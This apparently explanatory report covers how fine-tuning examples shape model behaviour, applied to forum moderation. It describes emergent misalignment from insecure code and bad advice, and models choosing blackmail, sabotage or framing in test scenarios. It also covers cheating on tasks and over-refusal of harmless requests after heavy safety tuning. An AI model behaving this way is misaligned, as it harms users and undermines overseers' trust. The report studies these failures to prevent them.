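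Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Some of that difference may come from the grading, because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies, which were graded as incoherent.

Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when only some of the training data is bad. When researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong.

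Rates of misaligned answers vary a lot between experiments, and between questions put to the same model. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying coherent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven. They found that a model's internal activity on a question before the training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. So the outcome depends partly on the model, and an operator can't predict it from the examples alone.

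### The same code for a cybersecurity class

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The answers still contained insecure code, but the model did not become broadly misaligned.

The difference makes sense given what each set of examples implies about the assistant. An assistant that hides a security hole in code a user expects to work is harming the person it works for, but one that writes the same code for a teacher who asked for a flawed program is helping.

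Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, examined the models trained with the educational context more closely. These models still wrote insecure code about as often as models trained without that context, so the context had changed only what they learned beyond code. But it hadn't completely removed the broader misalignment. With the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none with the same prompt.

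An operator who tested such a model only with its usual prompt would have found nothing wrong. The stated purpose seems to have limited the bad behaviour to a particular context, where it could still do harm.

### Why the lesson spreads

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the training answers more probable, and many different changes can achieve that. It doesn't compare rules by the size principle, which would favour "write insecure code" over "be malicious" because the narrower rule fits all the examples.

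Wang and colleagues suggest that the easiest change is often to strengthen a character the model has already learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Among 2.1 million features, they found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. If such a character is likely to give bad advice about cars, training on that advice will strengthen the character, including its tendency to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects such as bank robbery.

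*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that training blurs the model's idea of a helpful assistant with ideas related to misalignment. When the original models played a toxic character on request, their scores for care and fairness fell. The models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, which is hard to explain if they had simply adopted that character.

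Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on short statements of unusual taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model became somewhat misaligned. Statements of popular taste had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the model treated the odd preferences as a sign of bad intent, though this is a guess. The result should worry a community whose norms look strange to outsiders, because training a model on its examples could change the model's behaviour elsewhere even if the examples are innocent.

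### Stating the unwanted lesson during training

If the context around an example changes what a model learns from it, developers can choose that context deliberately. In inoculation prompting, they add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. The table shows how often a small Qwen model displayed just one of these traits on new questions, with a prompt asking it to be concise.

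| Instruction added during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The model learned both habits when no instruction was added. When an instruction was added, the model mostly learned only the habit that the instruction didn't mention, even though the training answers were identical. The 75% figure fell to 35% when the later prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

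Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the answers are. Fine-tuning reduces a loss of this form:

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x, θ)

Here x is a training prompt, y is its answer and θ stands for the model's weights. Suppose the model has a 1% probability of giving the insecure answer in a training example. Using natural logarithms, the loss on that example is 4.6. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7, which leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the weights.

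The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unusual tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers when the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still learned the narrow behaviour in each case.

A more specific instruction also prevented misalignment from the insecure code. It said that the model's code often contained a subtle error, and that the model was helpful and harmless outside code. A control instruction gave the same reassurance about other subjects but didn't mention the error, and it failed to prevent the misalignment. So the instruction had to explain what was odd about the examples, and the reassurance alone wasn't enough.

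Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on an accidental pattern in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on a set in which every review that mentioned ambiance scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower. In the test reviews, the pattern was reversed. A model trained normally did badly because it had learned to give high scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. When the researchers told the model in the training prompts that reviews about ambiance score higher, it relied on the pattern much less. The best wording recovered most of the lost accuracy, while instructions about food or shoe size helped far less.

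The forum's three removed adverts might all happen to come from new accounts, which would be the same kind of coincidence. Moderators who fine-tuned a model on many such adverts could try adding "posts from new accounts get removed" to the training prompts and leaving it out after training. But they would have to notice the coincidence first, and Wichers and colleagues list this requirement among the method's limitations.

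Small changes in wording can also affect how well an instruction works. Wichers and colleagues used a maths task to test ways to keep a model from learning to agree with users who were wrong. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In general, instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more also protected it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Showing the model an example program that cheated on its test worked about as well as the best written requests for cheating.

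A developer could therefore test candidate instructions before training, but some models won't follow any of them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour in experiments on emergent misalignment, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Wichers and colleagues tested the method on six models, and it also made two of them more likely to misbehave when asked.

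These results suggest that if a forum trains a model with "remove self-promotion" in every prompt and then deletes the sentence to save money, the model may not remove self-promotion without it. None of these studies tested moderation rules, but it would be safer to keep the sentence or to test the model without it.

### Teaching the reasons first

Operators usually want a model to learn the behaviour in their examples, and a statement can help with that in a different way. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime would help it reach a goal.

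Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these answers the assistant still declined, but it more often discussed the ethics of its choice. After training on the best set of these answers, the rate was about 3%.

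The extra reasoning probably accounts for much of this improvement, though the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues got equally good results from a much smaller and quite different set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. When they didn't revise that advice to fit Claude's constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%, so the subject of the examples alone wasn't enough.

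A model trained on narrow examples can also fail to generalize beyond them. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those scenarios, would have done about as well on the test, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenarios.

"Model spec midtraining", a term used in some 2026 work, means teaching a model a written specification before showing it examples of the wanted behaviour. In separate work, Kutasov and colleagues tested a similar order by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on generic chats. With a large collection of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The advantage over a model trained on the same chats but not the documents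 also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

So the same later examples led to better behaviour when the model was trained on the documents first. But those examples were mostly chats about ordinary tasks such as maths and coding, and weren't ambiguous cases of a particular norm. For a test closer to the forum case, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same three adverts, after first training one on documents explaining a ban on self-promotion and the other on documents explaining a ban on shop links. If the documents determine what the model learns from the adverts, only the second copy should remove the tile cutter post.

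### When safety examples cause too many refusals

Even examples of good behaviour can teach too broad a rule. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred examples of safe answers to the data for fine-tuning LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. These examples were only 3% of the data, but they made the model substantially safer without much loss of helpfulness on standard tests. But when the data contained too many safety examples, the model began to refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones.

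On the home repair forum, a model trained mostly on removed posts about bypassing circuit breakers might start removing questions about how to replace a breaker safely, because the two kinds of post share most of their vocabulary. Contrast cases should help, since a model trained on both kinds with different verdicts can't rely on the shared words to tell them apart.

LLaMA is several generations old, so its refusal rates are weak evidence about current models. The experiment still shows why a forum should check a fine-tuned model's precision as well as its recall.

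### Turning a policy into training examples

Most of the methods above start with examples. An operator that has a written policy but few past decisions can instead generate training examples from the policy. The appeal is a small classifier that is cheap to run and applies one policy well. Llama Guard 4, by contrast, followed Bluesky's policy poorly because Meta had trained it on different categories.

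Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, describe a system for this from the company Plurai. It needs a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples, between 10 and 30 in their tests. The system works as follows:

1. A model lists the ways in which cases can differ, such as how closely two messages resemble each other, and suggests many values for each.
2. It picks a value and a verdict at random and writes a case near the boundary that should deserve that verdict.
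3. One copy of the model defends the verdict before two others acting as judges, for up to two rounds.
4. If both judges agree with the verdict, the case joins the training set. If not, the model rewrites the case using their objections and tries again, or eventually drops it.

Mazza and Levi used GPT-5-mini for all these steps and generated 1,000 examples for each of four policies. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these examples. The table gives accuracy on 112 to 200 human-labelled test cases per policy.

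| Model | Repeated messages | Employee privacy | Research plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, given the policy | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1, given the policy | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, given the policy | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, given the policy | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
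| Qwen2.5 14B, given the policy | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning clearly helped the small models, but Mazza and Levi's figures don't quite support their claim that these models consistently outperform the larger ones. The fine-tuned Qwen model ties with GPT-5-mini on research plans and trails it slightly on repeated messages and privacy. GPT-4.1-nano's lead on repeated messages is about three cases out of 158. Both models clearly beat GPT-5-mini only on health advice, an odd result because GPT-5-mini wrote their training examples.

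Checking the examples through debate made a large difference. In a separate comparison on human-labelled cases, accuracy was 0.85 with the debate and 0.58 when the researchers trained on unchecked examples. It was 0.53 when a single model criticized and revised its own work. An operator who asks a chatbot for a thousand labelled examples and trains on them unchecked may therefore end up with a poor classifier.

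The operator can't learn from the debate what the policy means, though. One policy requires a special reply when a user repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The system wrote a case in which a user asked whether adding to a bet would raise the payout, then whether it would lower it, then what would happen if he removed something. One judge thought these were the same question reworded. The system dropped the second question and added a final one about cashing out early, which settled the verdict but removed the difficult case from the training set.

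Arguments can also change a judge's verdict. In a case about health advice, one judge first counted an explanation of how flu vaccines work as advice, then reversed its verdict after an argument that advice has to recommend something. That reading is sensible, but a health regulator might prefer the broader one. If the forum used this system on its "no self-promotion" rule, a model would probably decide whether the plumber's signature counts in the same way, and the moderators might never see the debate. They would do better to decide such cases themselves and add the verdicts to the policy before generating anything.

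Mazza and Levi's results support generating synthetic examples when an operator has almost no real ones. They don't show whether an operator with thousands of past decisions should do the same, because Mazza and Levi didn't compare their synthetic examples with an equal number of real, human-labelled ones.

### Before a forum trains on its own decisions

None of these experiments fine-tuned a model on a real community's removal decisions, so moderators can't infer that a few wrong labels would make their model malicious. Wrongly removing a post about boilers isn't much like telling someone to ignore a doctor. But moderators can't rule out that effect either, given what happened with the recorder solos.

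Operators and communities can infer that a good score on held-out posts isn't enough. They should also ask the model the same unrelated questions before and after training, using both its usual prompt and prompts that resemble the training data, because the cybersecurity prompt brought out answers that the usual one didn't. The test has to be fairly large. If the model gives a harmful answer to 1% of unrelated questions, a test of 100 questions will miss the problem about 37% of the time, and a test of 300 about 5% of the time.

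A misalignment test can miss changes inside a model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. A forum that fine-tunes an open-weight model could in principle look for such changes, but few volunteer moderators could do so in practice.

If the test finds a problem, more training may fix it. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through insecure code on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but the resulting model remained more likely to write insecure code. Unrelated good examples can therefore make a model seem fixed when some of the original fault remains, so the forum would have to recheck the model's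 removal decisions as well as its general behaviour.

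## What are the risks when many groups set their norms by example?

The same model may serve thousands of communities that disagree about norms. A forum for professional plumbers might require members to sign with their firm's name, which the home repair forum could treat as self-promotion.

Developers often train models towards the answers that people prefer on average, which treats disagreement between people as noise. Pluralistic alignment aims instead to make AI systems serve people and groups with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of it. An "Overton" pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A "distributionally" pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would. A "steerably" pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when someone directs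 it to. A moderation model has to either keep or remove a post, so communities mostly need it to be steerable.

Examples let a group steer a model without putting its norm into words or accepting a developer's idea of what "respectful" means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the hope that agreement on particular cases could guide a model more flexibly than principles chosen by an AI company or a majority. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes collecting such cases from experts, the public and language models to complement written principles.

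### How much examples say about a person's values

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares examples of a person's ratings with a written description of that person's values. The ratings covered subjects such as hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and political opinions. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to turn some of a person's ratings into a "value profile", with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". They then trained a smaller model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile, the original examples, demographic facts or no information about the person.

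They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions:

information = loss without it − loss with it

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual rating. Suppose the model gives the right rating a probability of 40% with no information about the person and 50% with examples. A profile that kept 70% of the information in the examples would raise the probability to about 47%.

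Examples predicted people's ratings best. Value profiles kept more than 70% of the examples' information on all four large datasets, although in one each "rater" was a value or duty rather than a person. Demographic facts usually added little, except on the political survey, where party or ideology was a strong predictor.

So a description can keep most of what examples convey, and people can read and edit it. But a model wrote these profiles from the ratings, so the study doesn't show how well people describe their own values. Several sets of values can also fit the same ratings, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

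Groups may not need many examples. *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) reports that steering a model with 50 labelled samples worked better than giving it no examples or putting a few in the prompt. The paper's methods also reduced false positives in hate speech detection.

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses only five examples at a time but also needs someone to specify, as numbers from 0 to 1, how much an answer should reflect values such as care or authority. The examples show a model how to score answers on each value, and the system picks the answer whose scores are closest to those numbers. Using examples for scoring and numbers for the target is sensible, but a forum would first have to express its norm as numbers.

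### Past mistakes become precedents

A model that learns from a community's decisions can learn its mistakes too, such as the harmless posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations.

*The Gray Area*, by Shayan Alipour and colleagues, shows where such mistakes can come from. The researchers studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In 87% of the disputed sequences of actions, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. (The paper also says that cases involving a bot make up only 46% of disputed actions, and it doesn't reconcile the two figures.)

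Many of the bots searched for keywords. One removed a comment about body fat from a self-described "europoor" because "europoor" was on a racism filter. Another, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched "tren". These bots applied stated rules far too literally. If a forum trains a model on their decisions, the model may repeat their mistakes even after the forum switches off the bots.

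A forum could reduce this risk by using only decisions that a person made or reviewed. But human review doesn't always separate mistakes from norms. In political communities, bots removed harmless comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot...", and moderators rarely restored them. The moderators may not have noticed, or they may have preferred a strict ban on the word "idiot". The label "removed" is the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the moderators which explanation is right.

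### Dialect and other accidents

As earlier examples showed, three removed adverts could all come from new accounts by coincidence. If removed posts share a dialect, that may not be a coincidence, because people may report or remove some members' posts more readily than others'.

Suppose that 100 of a forum's last 1,000 posts are in a minority dialect, and that 10% of those posts and 10% of the rest break the rules. Members report nearly every violation in the minority dialect, so moderators remove 9 of the 10. They remove only 45 of the other 90 violations. In the forum's records, moderators have removed 9% of posts in the minority dialect and 5% of the rest. A model trained on these records could learn that the dialect makes a violation almost twice as likely, when it makes no difference.

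Models may also bring their own bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which score answers during training to reflect human preferences. These models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching people's preferences when texts were in African American Language, and they often scored such texts below versions in White Mainstream English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that language models rated tweets in African American English as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse.

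Neither study tested whether models enforce a community's norms unfairly. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test this in their Bluesky study either, but they note that bias could come from the model, the policy or the past decisions used as examples.

A forum could add contrasting examples, such as an allowed question in the minority dialect and the same advert removed in both dialects. It could also test the model by rewriting posts from one dialect into the other and checking that its decisions stay the same. Stating the rule also helps, because a rule like "no self-promotion" doesn't depend on dialect. However, a model that associates a dialect with aggression might still apply a rule like "be polite" unfairly.

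### When members disagree

Whoever chooses the examples also decides whose view counts as the community's. Moderators of the 24 Reddit communities disagreed with one another, or with a bot, in about one in seven cases. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. So the final verdicts lean slightly towards the judgement of longer-serving moderators, who may be more skilled or may just have more authority. Ordinary members' views hardly appear in these records, except in their complaints.

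Alipour and colleagues also gave six models the communities' descriptions and written rules and asked for verdicts. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 across the two verdicts of 0.61 on cases that human moderators hadn't disputed and 0.51 on cases where they disagreed with each other. Guessing would score about 0.5. The models are old, but in the disputed cases a newer one would still have to predict which of two moderators made the final decision.

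Choosing annotators from the affected group doesn't remove the disagreement. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. Each group judged 100 posts about one slur. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21 for the three slurs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When annotators were asked to assume that the writer belonged to the group, agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.18.

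The study shows that a forum can't ask one Black or gay member for verdicts and assume that others would agree. It can't show what most members of any group think, because it had just 21 annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers, and posts without context are hard to judge.

Combining people's verdicts can hide disagreement. For their moral dilemmas, Adams and colleagues added up three people's labels, with +1 for an answer that supports a value, −1 for one that opposes it and 0 if the value doesn't apply. If one person chooses each label, the total is 0, the same as if all three thought the value irrelevant. A model trained on the total can't learn the difference between disagreement about a value and agreement that it doesn't apply.

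A forum can avoid this by keeping each person's verdict. Sorensen and colleagues' work on value profiles suggests it may not need a separate model for every member. When they sorted raters into two groups with similar profiles, they kept 60% of the useful information about toxicity ratings and 51% about political opinions. The toxicity groups cut across demographic lines. Raters were harder to group on hate speech, so two or three groups won't always be enough.

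Grouping members helps only when different members can get different results. If members can set their own filters, one can hide crude jokes while another keeps them. But in a shared forum, the plumber's post either stays up or comes down for everyone, so no model can satisfy members who disagree about it.

### Arguing with a set of examples

A set of examples is harder to dispute than a written rule, especially if nobody recorded why moderators decided each case. Of the 3.7 million Reddit comments that Alipour and colleagues studied, only 594,000, or 16%, had an interpretable reason attached to any decision.

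A forum may also have good reasons not to publish its past removals, though it can usually publish a written rule without embarrassing anyone. Removed posts can contain private addresses, threats or words their writer now regrets. The researchers didn't release their data, partly because identifying people in it could expose them to harm.

A model's accuracy doesn't show whether it decides cases for the reasons a group intended. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models made decisions under organizations' policies. In one area, models had similar accuracy even though some followed the intended process much more closely than others. A forum's model could likewise score well because most violations are obvious, yet decide difficult cases for reasons the members would reject.

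Members can use examples to challenge a decision if they can see the relevant ones. The plumber could point out that the closest past case was an advert with a price list, and that his post has no price list. For this to work, the forum should show him the cases behind the decision, with private details removed, and let someone overturn the decision. A written summary of the norm would also help, as long as the moderators check that it predicts the model's decisions.

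### Applying a norm to the wrong people

If each community's examples appear only in its own prompt, one community's norm shouldn't affect another's. That risk grows when a platform trains a single model on all the communities' decisions.

Suppose the platform has 900 signed answers that the home repair forum removed and 100 that the plumbers' forum allowed. If the training data doesn't say which forum each post came from, the best single guess is to remove them all. A model that did this would be right 90% of the time and wrong about every signed answer on the plumbers' forum. The platform might never notice if it looked only at overall accuracy.

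No study seems to have directly tested whether models apply one community's norm to another in this way. In the Reddit data, however, Llama 70B's agreement with human moderators on disputed cases would range from about 46% to 60% across typical communities, even though the model had each community's rules.

A model may also apply a norm too narrowly, as some people in the island experiment did when they limited a rule to the group whose violations they had seen. If the home repair forum's examples all come from newcomers, a model could exempt long-standing members. The forum could include a removed post from a ten-year member or write "this applies to everyone". Writing the sentence is easier, and it also covers groups that nobody thought to include in the examples.

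### When the model's defaults override a written rule

Written norms carry the opposite risk. Two communities with different norms may end up with much the same moderation because the model interprets both sets of rules according to habits from its training.

Reclaimed slurs show how this can happen. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of moderation models, examines a hate speech policy that bans racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. A post in which a member affectionately uses a reclaimed slur for a friend seems to fall under both parts. If the model has learned to treat the word itself as hateful, it will probably remove the post, and the community's written rule won't preserve the distinction its members make.

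Existing software can lean towards treating a slur as if an outsider wrote it. Chance and colleagues compared their annotators' answers with scores from Perspective API, a tool that rates toxic language. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the answers people gave when they assumed the writer was an outsider. Perspective API had no community rule to follow, so its scores show the default that such a rule would have to override.

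Training a model to follow different policies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's full policy to Shieldstral, a safety model designed to apply any policy an operator supplies. It flagged 34% of the random posts, compared with about 10% for the corresponding general-purpose Mistral model. Fewer than 3% of the random posts violated the policy. Shieldstral caught nearly all of these, but a community that wanted relaxed moderation would have lost about a third of its posts.

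*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tried to measure how often models keep their default verdicts despite a conflicting policy. The researchers first asked two small open models, without giving them a policy, to allow or remove 500 health claims and 500 posts, many of which were hateful or offensive. By default, Llama removed 31% of the health claims and Mistral removed 62%. The researchers then put a more permissive or a stricter policy in the system prompt. The table shows how often each model kept a verdict that the researchers counted as conflicting with the new policy.

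| Model and material | Permissive policy | Stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, health claims | 31% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B, health claims | 20% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hateful and other posts | 49% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B, hateful and other posts | 27% | 42% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers counted every item the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy, but that policy still allows health claims with mainstream support, so Llama was following it when it kept allowing such claims. They also counted every removed post as a conflict with the permissive policy, even though that policy still bans explicit dehumanization.

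Some of the failures must be real, though. Under the permissive policy, Llama still removed 183 posts, while human labellers had classed only 150 in the whole set as hate speech. So even if the policy banned all 150, Llama removed at least 33 posts it should have allowed. Mistral still removed about 110, and all of those removals could have been correct.

Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples labelled under each policy, and report that this made six of the eight results worse. But one of the six looks more like a success, because the model did roughly what a policy against offensive language should do. After training on the stricter policy, Llama changed its verdict on only 21% of the posts it had originally allowed, down from 48% with the written policy alone. The detailed rates imply that, of those originally allowed posts, it now removed 22 of the 28 that were hateful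 or offensive and left up 94 of the 99 that labellers considered neither.

The study therefore gives some evidence that a model's defaults can override a written policy, but it doesn't show that examples are worse than written rules at changing those defaults. Examples helped in Yang and colleagues' image filter, especially with unusual policies. A community could check whether defaults are overriding its rule by running the model with and without the rule on posts that members have already judged. If the rule changes few of the verdicts that ought to change, the community probably needs to add examples or use another model.

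### Who sets the limits

Some groups will want a model to enforce norms that harm their own members or outsiders. Sorensen and colleagues argue for letting people customize models within an acceptable range, and suggest that steering towards hate speech might fall outside it. They admit that choosing the range can be subjective or arbitrary. Setting the range also brings back some of the problems communities hoped to avoid by using examples, because a developer that prohibits hate speech has to decide whether a reclaimed slur counts.

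*Personalisation within bounds* (2023), by Hannah Kirk and colleagues, supports limits for other reasons. It warns that personalized models could reinforce people's biases, reduce them to fixed identities and narrow the information they see. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that people with more technical skill may benefit most from personalization. A forum whose moderators know how to choose contrast cases could get much better moderation than one whose moderators paste in their last three removals.

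Anthropic and OpenAI each rank developers, operators and users to determine whose instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. But someone has to notice the conflict first, and that is harder when groups set their norms by example than when they write rules.

Suppose a power tool company runs a support forum. If it tells a model to remove every report of an electric shock, the model or its developer can recognize that this endangers customers. But if the company instead supplies ten such reports labelled "off topic", perhaps because a careless employee filed them that way, the model might learn to hide these warnings without anyone having written a harmful rule.

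Complaints about moderators create a similar conflict, and they were among the most prominent subjects of the disputed Reddit comments. A forum can reasonably remove abuse of its volunteer moderators, but if its examples of comments to remove also include polite appeals, members may lose their only way to object.

A developer could ask the model to state the rule it infers from an operator's examples and compare that rule with the developer's own limits. But the model may not behave as its summary describes, so the developer should also test it on cases the operator didn't choose, such as a customer reporting a shock from a drill. The operator can decide what its forum is for within the developer's limits. When its examples would keep users from learning about a danger, the users' safety should come first, whether or not the operator meant to hide the danger.
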